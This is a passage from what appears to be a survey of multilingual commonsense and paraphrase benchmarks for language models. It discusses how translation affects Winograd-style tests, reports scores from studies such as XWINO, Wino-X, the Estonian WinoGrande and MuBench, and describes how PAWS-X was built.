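Speakers of Spanish and Italian often leave the pronoun out, which can preserve the ambiguity, but the rest of the sentence may still reveal the answer. In Spanish, *trofeo* (trophy) is masculine and *maleta* (suitcase) is feminine. "Es demasiado grande" ("is too large") could describe either of them. For "too small", the translator must write *pequeña* if the suitcase is meant, and the feminine ending gives away the answer in that version. An evaluator who scores a model by replacing the pronoun with each candidate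 must also decide where to put the candidate when the pronoun is missing.

Estonian has no grammatical gender, but its verb agreement can still give away the answer to a Winograd schema. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025), which translates the WinoGrande test set, includes an item in which a girl eats less beans than meat "because the _ made her full". The correct answer is "meat". English "made" fits either noun, but the Estonian verb *tegi* is singular and "beans" is plural, so the grammar of a machine translation gave away the answer. The human translator rephrased the clause as "she became full from the _", which works with either noun.

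In another item, the speaker prefers her own necklace to a friend's bracelet "because the _ is cheap". English "cheap" can mean inexpensive or of poor quality, and the second meaning makes the bracelet the right answer. The usual Estonian equivalent, *odav*, refers mainly to price. A literal translation would make the necklace a reasonable answer too, because a person might prefer jewellery that cost less. The translator used *maitsetu* ("tacky") instead.

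Translating the answer options can also introduce grammatical errors. An English noun usually has the same form in the list of options as in the sentence, but an Estonian noun takes one of 14 cases, depending on its role. The machine translation system translated the options separately from the sentence and usually put them in the nominative, the dictionary form. In an item about a sticky remote control, the blank had to mean "because of the water", which requires *vee*, but the option was *vesi*. When neither option fits the sentence grammatically, a model's preference between them may have little to do with meaning.

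In the same item, the remote has water and jello on it, and the machine translation used *želee* for jello in one twin and *tarretis* in the other. The twins then differed in more than the words that reverse the answer, so other clues no longer cancelled out. Translation can also change word associations. WinoGrande's filter relied on an English language model, so its results don't guarantee that two words are unrelated in Estonian text.

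Some schemas also depend on knowledge that is common in only one culture. In one of the original English schemas, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. Kocijan and colleagues note that the example may not work so well where college is nearly free. In a WinoGrande item, one woman lives in the city and another in the desert, and the model has to decide which of them thinks it common to see a cactus in the yard. In the Estonian version, one woman lives on the mainland and the other on an island, and the plant is a juniper, which Estonians associate with their islands. This preserves the structure of the puzzle, but a model needs a different fact to solve it.

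### Wino-X: keeping only the items that survive

Researchers can discard items that translation spoils instead of repairing them. In *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) translated suitable schemas from WinoGrande's 9,630 about physical objects into German, French and Russian with Google's translation service. They excluded candidates that were people or animals, among other cases. In French and Russian, they also removed every item whose two candidates differed in gender. They did not apply this filter to German, where an adjective after "is" has the same form for every gender. This left 2,917 schemas in German, 1,396 in French and 743 in Russian, each paired with its English original.

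The surviving items differ between languages, so the French and Russian scores are not directly comparable with each other, but each can be compared with the English score on the same items. The larger version of XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020, scored 61% in German, 60% in French and 59% in Russian, compared with 62% to 63% in English on the matching items. The smaller version scored close to chance in every language.

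Before fine-tuning, the smaller model performed at about chance level in every language, so the gap between English and the other languages was at most one point. When Emelin and Sennrich fine-tuned it on English WinoGrande items, its accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in English but only 5 to 7 points in the other languages, which widened the gap to seven or eight points.

Wino-X also includes a set for translation systems, which uses gender as Winograd first intended. Emelin and Sennrich kept sentences whose candidate referents differ in gender in translation, and gave each system two translations, one with the right pronoun and one with the wrong one. Three systems per language scored between 49.6% and 51.1%, which is chance level. Bilingual people scored 84% in German, 88% in French and 87% in Russian. These scores are below the human score of 94% on English WinoGrande, probably in part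 because automatic translation left some faulty items.

### How XWINO came together

Tikhonov and Ryabinin compiled XWINO from existing national datasets and translated no schemas themselves. Translators in several countries had adapted the original English schemas, each with their own changes and omissions, so items in different languages may come from the same English sentence without being translations of one another.

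The parts also follow different standards. The English part has 2,325 items, about eight times as many as the original collection, so most of them must come from later sets, which tend to have looser rules. Kocijan and colleagues describe one early such set, with 1,886 examples, as an easier variation of the challenge because several examples can be solved with a web search.

Converting the items to a common format eliminated 29% of them, leaving 3,961. Only a little more than half of the items in the five languages other than English remained, a heavier loss than in English. An item's original format determined whether it was kept, and that format may be related to the item's difficulty.

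Expanding the Chinese part from 16 items to 504 made its scores much more precise but less comparable. Muennighoff, Sutawika and colleagues, the team that trained BLOOMZ, took the additional items from CLUE, a collection of Chinese language tests. Kocijan and colleagues describe its Winograd set as 1,838 questions from 36 contemporary literary works, each about whether a given pronoun and noun refer to the same thing. Sentences from books rarely come in near-identical pairs with different answers, so clues such as word order don't cancel out. The expanded part mostly measures how well a model follows pronouns in literary prose, so Chinese scores from before and after the expansion measure different things.

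### WinoGrande in Estonian

The Estonian study is the most careful comparison of human and machine translation for this kind of test. A master's student in translation studies translated all 1,767 items of the WinoGrande test set and revised them with a professional translator. They replaced all the English names with Estonian ones and adapted other details, such as places, brands, foods and plants, in 53 items. They also corrected 89 items (5%) that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Two other members of the team then answered the Estonian questions and scored 95% and 92%, about the same as people do in English. One found 22 items undecidable and the other found 106, but only eight items were on both lists.

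Ojastu and colleagues also made two machine translations, one by GPT-4o with a short prompt and one by GPT-4.1 with detailed instructions. The instructions covered the problems of case, number and twins, and included worked examples and a list of Estonian names in all 14 cases. The researchers tested 12 models on each version, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | English | Estonian, human translation | Gap with human translation, in points | Estonian, machine, short prompt | Estonian, machine, detailed prompt |
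|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 93.7% | 1.0 | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 91.1% | −1.5 | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 88.6% | −0.8 | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 82.6% | 2.8 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 83.5% | 82.9% | 0.6 | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.3% | 78.4% | 5.9 | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 71.4% | 12.0 | 65.7% | 66.2% |
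| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9% | 74.8% | 5.1 | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.6% | 74.6% | −1.0 | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 59.6% | 61.3% | −1.7 | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 54.2% | 1.3 | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 51.9% | 51.5% | 0.4 | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The five proprietary models, at the top of the table, have an average gap between English and Estonian of 0.4 points with the human translation and about 7 points with either machine translation. A researcher who used only a machine translation would have reported a clear language gap for these models, when there is almost none with the human translation. The four larger open models have an average gap of 5.5 points even with the human translation. Qwen scores 12 points lower in Estonian than in English, while Gemma scores one point higher. The three small models score too close to chance for their gaps to mean much.

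The human translation slightly understates the gap between English and Estonian, because the team corrected 89 faulty items in Estonian but left the English originals unchanged. On these items, the four larger open models averaged 56.5% in English and 73.0% in Estonian. On the 1,617 items that the team considered comparable, they averaged 81.3% and 74.7%, a gap of 6.6 points instead of 5.5. Ojastu and colleagues give no such breakdown for the proprietary models. If the corrections helped those models as much, their gap would still be small, at a little over one point.

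The adapted items are weak evidence that local content helps. In Estonian, the larger open models scored 6 points higher on them than on the comparable items, but the English originals of the adapted items were also easier, by about 7 points. Many of the adaptations were also irrelevant to the answer. In one item, for instance, the translators replaced the video game Mortal Kombat with an Estonian board game, but the puzzle was only about who congratulates whom on winning.

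To find out why machine translation lowered the scores, the student translator compared each of the 1,617 comparable items with its English original. The translation made with the short prompt changed the meaning of 246 items (15.2%), and the one made with the detailed prompt changed 191 (11.8%). In one changed item, Jessica's dog bites Christine's cat in English, but the cat bites the dog in Estonian. The table gives the average accuracy of the four larger open models on the short-prompt translation.

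| | Items | Machine translation | Human translation of the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 246 | 66.1% | 77.9% |
| Meaning preserved | 1,371 | 70.8% | 74.1% |

Items whose meaning had changed in translation lowered scores more per item, but there were far fewer of them. By these figures, a model lost about 29 correct answers on the changed items and about 45 on the others, whose meaning a trained translator had judged to be intact. Wrong cases and awkward phrasing may explain the losses on the intact items, but the team did not test for them. Checking that a translation means the same as the original, as many test makers do, would have missed most of the loss.

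Machine translation did worst on the items already faulty in English. The larger open models averaged 44.9%, which is below chance, on the translations of these items made with the detailed prompt. The human translators had noticed the faults because they had to solve each puzzle to translate it.

### WinoGrande in African languages

A faithful, grammatical translation can still describe situations that its readers find odd. Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, paid freelance translators to translate 3,674 WinoGrande items into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga. A second person checked each translation and corrected between 5% of the items in Sesotho and 65% in Shona. Two more people then rated the results, and both judged the translation completely wrong in only 0.2% of cases. The study also used existing translations into Afrikaans,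 Zulu and Xhosa.

The raters also judged whether a typical native speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. One example is about two women who disagree over whether the dance track "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written, and the model has to decide which of them bought a ticket to a jazz concert. Among items with an adequate translation, the researchers counted a sentence as culturally appropriate only if both raters called it typical. By this rule, 20.6% of all items were inappropriate. The rule is strict, since one "maybe" was enough to fail a sentence. Some sentences may also be just as strange in English.

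To separate the two possibilities, Alhanai and colleagues compared the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on both groups of items. In the African languages, it scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the appropriate items, ranging from −0.6 in Xhosa to 12.6 in Shona. After they subtracted the difference for the same items in English, the average was 3.0 points. The effect was no larger than in English in four of the 11 languages, so the evidence that culture affects the model's scores is modest.

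Cultural mismatch also explains very little of the language gap. GPT-4o scored 83.9% in English and averaged 64.8% in the 11 African languages, ranging from 79.7% in Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch, to 50.2% in Bambara, no better than guessing. If it had scored three points higher on the culturally inappropriate fifth of the items, its average would have risen by less than one point, and the gap is 19 points. Unsuitable items are still a good reason to write better tests for speakers of these languages. Of the other eight models in the study, only GPT-4 averaged clearly above chance.

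### What a translated schema still measures

A well-translated schema measures whether a model can follow a short everyday text in a language well enough to decide which of two things a phrase refers to. If the English items have the same content and corrections, a difference in scores between the two languages is good evidence of a gap in that skill. It is poor evidence about common sense in general, because even in English a high score does not demonstrate common sense. It is also poor evidence about what speakers of the language take for granted, because people writing in English chose the situations.

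A translated test also leaves out ambiguities that English doesn't have. Davis gives a German example in which Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar, and the next sentence begins with *Ihre Mutter*, which can mean "their mother" or "her mother". Readers take her to be the kittens' mother if the sentence says she was dead, and Marie's if it says she was displeased. German speakers resolve such cases all the time, but English has different words for "her" and "their", so a translator working from English schemas would have no reason to produce one.

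Many published scores come from tests with less careful translations. Of the 12 other WinoGrande translation projects that Ojastu and colleagues list, four used human translators, four had people correct a machine translation, and four relied on machine translation alone, including those for Italian, Romanian and Lithuanian. Scores on the machine-translated versions can be too high as well as too low. A garbled sentence usually lowers a model's score, but a verb or adjective that agrees with only one candidate can raise it, and the overall accuracy doesn't show which effect is larger.

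## Results on Winograd and other commonsense tests

mBERT, a multilingual model that Google released in 2018, scored about 50% on XWINO in every language with enough items to judge, English included. By 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was answering about 94% of WinoGrande's problems correctly in both English and Estonian. Between those dates, scores usually rose in English first, so the language gap often grew before it shrank.

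### Training on schemas in one language

Tikhonov and Ryabinin tested mBERT and XLM-R-Large, a bigger multilingual model from Facebook. Both models were trained to restore hidden words, so the simplest test is to hide the pronoun and compare the probabilities of the two candidates in its place. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole XLM-R network on nine-tenths of the English schemas to prefer the right candidate. They then tested it on the other languages and on the remaining English schemas, about 230.

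| | English | French | Japanese | Russian | Portuguese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, no training on schemas | 53.6% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 51.8% | 50.2% | 31.3% |
| XLM-R, no training on schemas | 58.8% | 56.6% | 61.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on English schemas | 83.3% | 70.6% | 81.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 72.5% |

Fine-tuning mBERT in the same way did not help. The model learned to answer every training item correctly, but scored 48% on the held-out English items and averaged 51% in the other languages. XLM-R improved in all six languages, and most of its gain in English carried over to the others. The Chinese and French scores are rough because there are only 16 Chinese items and 83 French ones. The gaps of 8 to 9 points between English and Russian or Portuguese are larger than chance would explain, but the 2-point gap between English and Japanese could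 be due to chance.

The transfer may look better than it was, because the training and test items probably overlap. The Japanese collection had 1,886 items before filtering, the same number as an early English set that forms part of XWINO's English section, so it is probably a translation of that set. The Portuguese collection had 285, the same number as the original English schemas. A model fine-tuned on the English section may therefore have been trained on the English versions of many test items, along with their answers. XLM-R scored 100% on its training items, which shows that it could memorise them. Transfer was much weaker in Wino-X, where the smaller XLM-R gained far less in other languages than in English.

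The researchers repeated the fine-tuning in each of the other languages. XLM-R averaged 65% in the remaining languages after training on Japanese or Portuguese and 63% after Russian, compared with 75% after English. Training on the French or Chinese schemas left it at 59%, about the same as before fine-tuning. This order largely follows the number of training items, from 2,325 in English to 16 in Chinese, so it doesn't show that English is a better language to learn the task from.

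### The attention-head experiment

Tikhonov and Ryabinin also asked whether XLM-R uses the same parts of its network to resolve pronouns in every language. Like the other models in this section, XLM-R is a transformer, a network made of layers that each contain several attention heads. A head computes how much each token in a sentence should draw on every other token. For tokens i and j, the weight is

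α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

where q_i and k_j are lists of numbers that the head derives from the two tokens, and the sum runs over all tokens in the sentence. XLM-R-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads.

The method works in four steps:

1. The researchers hide the pronoun and run the sentence through the network.
2. For each head, they record the weight from each candidate to the position of the pronoun, averaged over the candidate's tokens.
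3. They subtract the second candidate's weight from the first's, which leaves one number per head, d₁ to d₃₈₄.
4. They fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the first candidate is right as 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₃₈₄d₃₈₄))).

Training changes only b and the 384 weights w, leaving the network as it was. Trained on English, this small classifier scored 67% on held-out English items, 68% in French, 69% in Japanese, 70% in Russian and 67% in Portuguese. Its accuracy barely differed between languages, though it was much less accurate than the fine-tuned model in English and Japanese. It also scored only 72% on its own training items, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its results in other languages.

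The researchers then picked the five heads with the largest average weights across the six languages and trained new classifiers on only those five. For comparison, they did the same with five heads chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy in the languages other than the training language. The last row is for a method with no training, which picks the candidate that receives the most attention from the heads. Its averages cover all six languages.

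| Training language | All 384 heads | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.7% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Japanese | 67.4% | 66.5% | 64.2% |
| Portuguese | 67.4% | 66.3% | 64.0% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| French | 63.6% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Chinese | 50.6% | 47.4% | 58.3% |
| None | 56.2% | 65.6% | 56.6% |

These results don't fully support Tikhonov and Ryabinin's conclusion that a small set of heads, the same in every language, specialises in commonsense reasoning. In four of the six rows with training, five random heads score only 2.2 to 2.4 points below the selected ones, and the comparison uses a single random set. The nine-point difference in the last row is stronger evidence, but the researchers chose the heads using labelled schemas from all six languages, so this version of the method did benefit from training data, including data in the test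 languages. They also never switched the five heads off to see whether the model got worse. The Chinese row is weak evidence either way, because about a dozen examples are too few to fit 384 weights reliably.

A more cautious reading is that many attention heads carry information about which noun a pronoun refers to, and that a rule for reading it in one language also works in others. That would help explain why transfer between languages is possible. The results don't show that this information amounts to common sense, because gender and number also help to identify a pronoun's referent.

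### Prompting without fine-tuning

XGLM and mGPT, decoder-only models from 2021 and 2022, could be tested on Winograd schemas with only a prompt. Shliazhko and colleagues tested both on four of XWINO's languages, giving either no worked examples or several.

| Model | Worked examples | English | Japanese | Russian | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 1.7B | 0 | 56.3% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
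| mGPT 1.3B | 0 | 57.2% | 55.4% | 55.9% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| mGPT 13B | 0 | 60.8% | 55.5% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| mGPT 13B | 4 | 64.2% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 58.5% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 0 | 61.1% | 56.7% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 4 | 68.7% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 64.2% |

Without examples, the largest models scored only 2 to 4 points higher in English than in the other three languages on average. Four examples raised XGLM's score by 8 points in English and 9 in Japanese, but by 3 in Portuguese and less than 1 in Russian. mGPT improved in English and by half a point in Japanese, but not in Portuguese or Russian. The average gap between English and the other languages therefore more than doubled in both models, to 6 points for XGLM and 8 for mGPT. With 16 examples, mGPT was 9 points worse in Russian than in English, although its developers are Russian. Some of this is noise,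 since there are only 315 Russian items and the team ran mGPT once with each number of examples. But the general pattern is plausible, because the examples were in the language of the test and a model that is weak in a language will also learn less from examples in it.

BLOOM scored close to chance on XWINO without examples, while its instruction-trained version, BLOOMZ, averaged about 60% and mT0 about 70%. Although mT0 has 13 billion parameters and BLOOMZ has 176 billion, Sutawika and colleagues attribute mT0's lead to its architecture and longer pretraining. When they also translated the instructions in the training data, mT0 rose to 73.2% with English prompts and 72.3% with translated ones. The same change made almost no difference to BLOOMZ, which stayed between 58% and 60%.

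Instruction training helped models of every size, even the smallest BLOOM model (560 million parameters), and helped larger ones more. A version of BLOOMZ whose instruction training used only English tasks also improved by more than half on sentence completion in other languages.

Most surprisingly, after instruction training, BLOOMZ could do new tasks even in some languages that BLOOM's developers had left out of its training text. Its accuracy on XNLI, the inference test, rose in every such language, including Thai, which barely appeared in that text. Sutawika and colleagues considered whether a model could beat chance on XNLI with little or no understanding of the language. They counted the characters one would have to change to turn the first sentence of each pair into the second, and found that this number differed with the correct answer, but they thought the difference too small to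 explain the result. However, a model can beat chance and still perform far worse than it does in English.

### XCOPA and XStoryCloze

XWINO contains no language with really scarce digital text. XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test, does. It has 500 test items in each of 11 languages, among them Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points. The table gives the scores that Shliazhko and colleagues obtained for mGPT without examples and for XGLM with 16. (Their scores for XGLM 7.5B without examples are identical to those of XGLM 1.7B in all 11 languages, which is probably a copying error.)

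| Language | mGPT 13B, no examples | XGLM 7.5B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| Indonesian | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| Estonian | 49.8% | 66.2% |
| Italian | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| Chinese | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Swahili | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Thai | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Haitian Creole | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| Turkish | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| Tamil | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| Quechua | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Average | 56.2% | 62.5% |

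mGPT guessed in three languages. Its training text did not include Quechua or Haitian Creole, and Estonian, though on the list of its languages, is missing from the table of its training data. XGLM's developers, in contrast, oversampled Estonian by mistake, and Estonian became one of its best languages on this test. The amount of training text does not explain everything. XGLM did about as well in Haitian Creole as in Turkish, and better in Swahili than in Tamil.

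In Quechua, XGLM scored 50%, the score expected from random guessing, whether it was given one, four or 16 examples. Going from one example to 16 raised its scores by 4 to 6 points in Vietnamese, Estonian and Chinese. An average across languages can hide a result like the one in Quechua. For example, a model with 84% accuracy in ten languages and 50% in an eleventh averages 81%.

XCOPA originally had no English part, so Lin and colleagues added the English test on which it is based. Using 100 development items per language, they gave XGLM 7.5B an English template and no examples. It scored 69% in English, 63% in Chinese, 54% in Swahili and 53% in Thai. With a template written in Chinese by a native speaker, the Chinese score rose to 69%. Putting two connecting words, "because" and "so", into Chinese thus closed the six-point gap with English, although 100 items are too few to measure a difference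 of that size reliably. The Chinese template lowered the Swahili score to 47%.

Lin and colleagues also created XStoryCloze, the story-ending test. Professional translators translated the English items into ten languages, including Telugu, Basque and Burmese. The test set contains 1,511 of these items. XGLM 7.5B averaged 65.4% without examples and 66.5% with four. BLOOMZ and mT0 later averaged about 82%.

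These results also show that a model can have a smaller language gap because it is better in other languages or because it is worse in English. On commonsense tests in several languages, XGLM beat a similarly sized version of GPT-3, which was trained mostly on English, by 7.4 points without examples and 9.4 points with four. But on eight English tasks it scored 10.9 points lower on average. The smaller gap of a model with more balanced training text can therefore come partly from weaker English, which doesn't benefit speakers of other languages.

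### WinoGrande in 61 languages

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of testing to 61 languages in *MUBENCH*. They had GPT-4o translate 12 English tests, including WinoGrande and StoryCloze, for about $57,000. If an item failed their checks in one language, they removed it from all of them, which left 1,260 WinoGrande items per language. Unlike XWINO, MUBENCH therefore has the same items in every language.

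The team tested mainly base models, giving them no worked examples and comparing the likelihood they assigned to the two completed sentences. GPT-4o instead received instructions in the language of the test and had to answer in a required format. The table shows WinoGrande results for two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy retained, where chance is 50%.

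| Model | English | Average, all languages | Gap, in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 53.8% | 50.4% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.4% | 50.5% | 10.9 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4% | 51.7% | 14.7 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.9% | 57.0% | 17.9 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.0% | 59.2% | 18.8 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.4% | 51.6% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.4% | 56.0% | 11.4 | 34% |
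| Gemma 3 12B | 73.0% | 61.4% | 11.6 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.8% | 63.5% | 13.3 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 71.7% | 10.4 | 68% |

The smallest Qwen model has the smallest gap in points between languages in the table, and the largest has the biggest. The small gap is a floor effect, since the smallest model is guessing in almost every language and is barely above chance in English. Between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 gained 12.5 points in English and 1.3 on average. From 7 to 72 billion, it gained 11.6 in English and 7.5 on average. The smaller models learned to solve these problems mainly in English, and only the larger ones began to solve them in other languages.

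The smallest model scores 3.8 points above chance in English and 0.4 in the average language, so it retains 10% of its above-chance score. The largest scores 28.0 and 9.2, and retains 33%. The 10% figure is very uncertain because the smallest model's English score is so close to chance. A third measure, the ratio of error rates, shows a wider gap for the largest model, as the difference in points does. On average, the smallest model makes 1.07 times as many errors as in English, and the largest makes 1.86 times as many. The largest model is better than the smallest in the average language, but its advantage is much greater in English. Han and colleagues conclude that gaps don't consistently narrow as models grow, and begin to close only when the English score approaches its maximum.

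(The table leaves out the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It did worse than the 7B model in English and averaged 50.2%, and it also did unusually badly on a test of factual knowledge, so there may have been a fault in how the team ran it.)

The gap between languages depends on more than model size. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B are about equally good in English, but Gemma's average is more than 4 points higher. The previous Gemma model of the same size had almost the same English score, 76.6%, but a lower average, 60.8%. Google therefore reduced the gap by 2.5 points in one generation without lowering the English score. The Estonian study, which used a human translation and instruction-trained versions of these models, also found a large gap for Qwen2.5 72B and none for Gemma 3 27B.

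Babel-83B, which its developers built by training Qwen2.5 further to serve the 25 most widely spoken languages, averaged 58.5% on WinoGrande across 61 languages, slightly below Qwen2.5 72B. This average may not reflect gains in the 25 languages that Babel targets.

Results on two other commonsense tests help interpret those on WinoGrande. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text, so random guessing would score 25%. Each cell gives the English score followed by the average.

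| Test | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 99.3% / 97.7% | 87.5% / 79.1% | 87.3% / 71.9% |
| WinoGrande | 82.0% / 71.7% | 76.8% / 63.5% | 78.0% / 59.2% |
| HellaSwag | 93.8% / 83.0% | 80.4% / 66.1% | 83.8% / 55.0% |

GPT-4o's gap on StoryCloze is only 1.6 points. Its average over 61 languages was 97.7%, which it could not have reached if it had been guessing in three or more of them. This is good evidence that it could follow simple stories in nearly all of these languages. But StoryCloze is now too easy to measure differences between strong models, and GPT-4o's gap of about 10 points on the other two tests shows that it still did worse outside English on harder problems.

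An open model's small gap between languages can also be misleading. On StoryCloze, Gemma 3 12B has the smallest gap of any open model in the study, at 4.0 points, but it scores only 59% in English, while the 1B version scores 68%. Either the 12B model is unexpectedly bad at this test or the scoring failed, and in both cases the small gap is uninformative.

### How much of the WinoGrande gap is due to translation

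Machine translation probably accounts for some of the gaps on WinoGrande. In Estonian, the proprietary models scored 6 to 7 points lower on a machine translation than on a human one. If the loss were the same in the average MuBench language, it would explain more than half of GPT-4o's 10.4-point gap, but only about a third of Qwen2.5 72B's.

Han and colleagues took more care with translation than most. They told GPT-4o not to give away the correct answer when translating. They also had it translate each item back into English, compare the result with the original and redo poor translations. Human raters gave the WinoGrande translations an average of 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. But these checks concern meaning, leftover English words and cultural fit, and in Estonian most of the loss came from items whose meaning was intact.

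The checks were also weakest in the languages where problems are most likely. Raters compared translations with the originals in 15 languages, including French, Korean, Turkish and Tagalog, but not in Burmese, Khmer or Swahili. GPT-4o's average drop from English across all 12 tests was especially clear in Tagalog and Burmese. For Burmese, these data can't show whether GPT-4o failed to understand good sentences or had written bad ones as the translator. There were also drops in Chinese and German, which have plenty of training text.

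A separate experiment in the same study varied the training data. Han and colleagues trained six models with 1.2 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, 500 billion tokens each. For some models, they replaced 10 or 40 billion tokens with English texts paired with Chinese translations. When 90% of the training text was English, 10 billion tokens of paired text raised the Chinese scores to those of a model trained on equal amounts of both languages. This suggests that translated text can partly make up for a lack of original text. With 40 billion tokens, some scores fell again, including those on WinoGrande. However, models of this size score close to what guessing would give on WinoGrande outside English, so that drop may be due to chance.

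### Where gaps remain and where there are no scores

The evidence for closed gaps comes from strong proprietary models on short problems. GPT-4o had almost no gap on StoryCloze in 2024, and the proprietary models of 2025 had almost none on WinoGrande in Estonian. Estonian has only about 1.1 million native speakers, so the gap can close even for a language with few speakers. But Estonian has a lot of digital text for its size. Han and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.14% of Common Crawl, 14 times the share of Swahili, which has about 16 million native speakers.

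The largest known gaps are in African languages, where GPT-4o's WinoGrande scores in 2024 were on average 19 points lower than in English. Progress in Estonian since then is a reason to expect newer models to score higher in African languages, but it doesn't show that they do. Similarly, the XCOPA scores for Quechua above are from models that were weak in every language, so they don't show what a current assistant can do.

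Most languages have no test of this kind. XWINO, XCOPA and XStoryCloze together cover 22 languages, while mT5 was trained on 101. MuBench brings the total to more than 60, and the African translations of WinoGrande bring it to a little over 70. Han and colleagues describe MuBench's 61 languages as the most widely spoken by number of native speakers, but they include Icelandic, which has about 314,000. Their language table lists 52, and the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa are Swahili and Afrikaans. Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic are missing from the table, although each has tens of millions of speakers.

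Even developers who aim to serve small languages have rarely run commonsense tests in them. Shliazhko and colleagues trained mGPT on about 60 languages and tested its common sense in 13 of them and two others. For Tuvan, Yakut and most of the other small languages that distinguish mGPT from other models, they reported only perplexity, which does not show whether the model can work out what a sentence means.

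## Paraphrase tests and what they show

A paraphrase test measures how well a model can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. It shows whether the model can work out what a sentence means, which perplexity does not, and it requires little common sense, unlike a Winograd schema. The usual multilingual test is PAWS-X, which has nearly the same sentence pairs in English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

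### Why the sentences share almost all their words

Sentences can be more or less close in meaning. *Apples to Apples?* disputes the common assumption that paraphrases are identical in meaning, since one may carry more information than the other. For PAWS, the English test behind PAWS-X, researchers at Google asked five raters to judge, yes or no, whether each pair was a paraphrase, and kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. In one pair that counts as a paraphrase, a man moves to New York City in the first sentence and to New York in the second.

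The researchers wanted pairs like the one about flights between New York and Florida because earlier collections had very few. Among 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, only about 1,000 had the same words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on such data learns to treat sentences that share words as paraphrases. According to *PAWS*, BERT, an English model from 2018, scored 90.5% on the Quora test set but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that labels every pair a paraphrase. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training, BERT scored 85.0%. A simpler model that ignores word order improved only from 29% to 30% with the same addition.

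The researchers made the pairs in three steps:

1. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and used a language model to filter out unnatural results. Raters judged that 88% of the Wikipedia pairs from this step were not paraphrases.
2. A translation system translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which slightly changed their wording or order. Raters accepted 95% of these pairs as paraphrases.
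3. The researchers combined the results. If sentence A means the same as B but not the same as C, then B and C must differ, so B and C became a new pair with the label "not paraphrases".

The third step balances the two answers, but a rule assigns its labels instead of raters. The rule also labels B and C as paraphrases of each other if both match A, although small differences could add up.

*ParaFusion* (2024) rates the paraphrases in the Wikipedia part of PAWS above those in other collections, but finds that their sentence structure varies too little. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) takes the opposite approach to PAWS and looks for paraphrases that share as few words as possible. A high score on PAWS mainly shows that a model takes account of word order and sentence structure. PAWS doesn't test whether the model can recognise the same idea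 in entirely different words.

### Seven versions of the same pairs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made *PAWS-X* by drawing 4,000 pairs at random from the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 2,000 for development (choosing a model's settings) and 2,000 for testing. Professional translators translated the sentences into the six other languages, but could not translate some, such as "Park Green took over No", which is probably a product of the word swapping. The team left out these pairs, less than 2% of the total. The test sets range from 1,946 pairs in Japanese to 1,999 in Spanish, so the standard error of a score is about one point or less. The 49,401 training pairs in each language are machine translations.

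Each translated pair kept its English label. In the test set, 45.4% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "no" scores 54.6%.

The translators saw each sentence without its partner, so that one translation would not influence the other. A second person checked a sample, and the agreed standard was that fewer than 5% of words could be wrong. Sentences in the Wikipedia part of PAWS average about 21 words, so this standard allows roughly one wrong word per sentence, and one word can decide the answer in this test. The true error rate may be much lower, but Yang and colleagues checked only ten pairs per language themselves.

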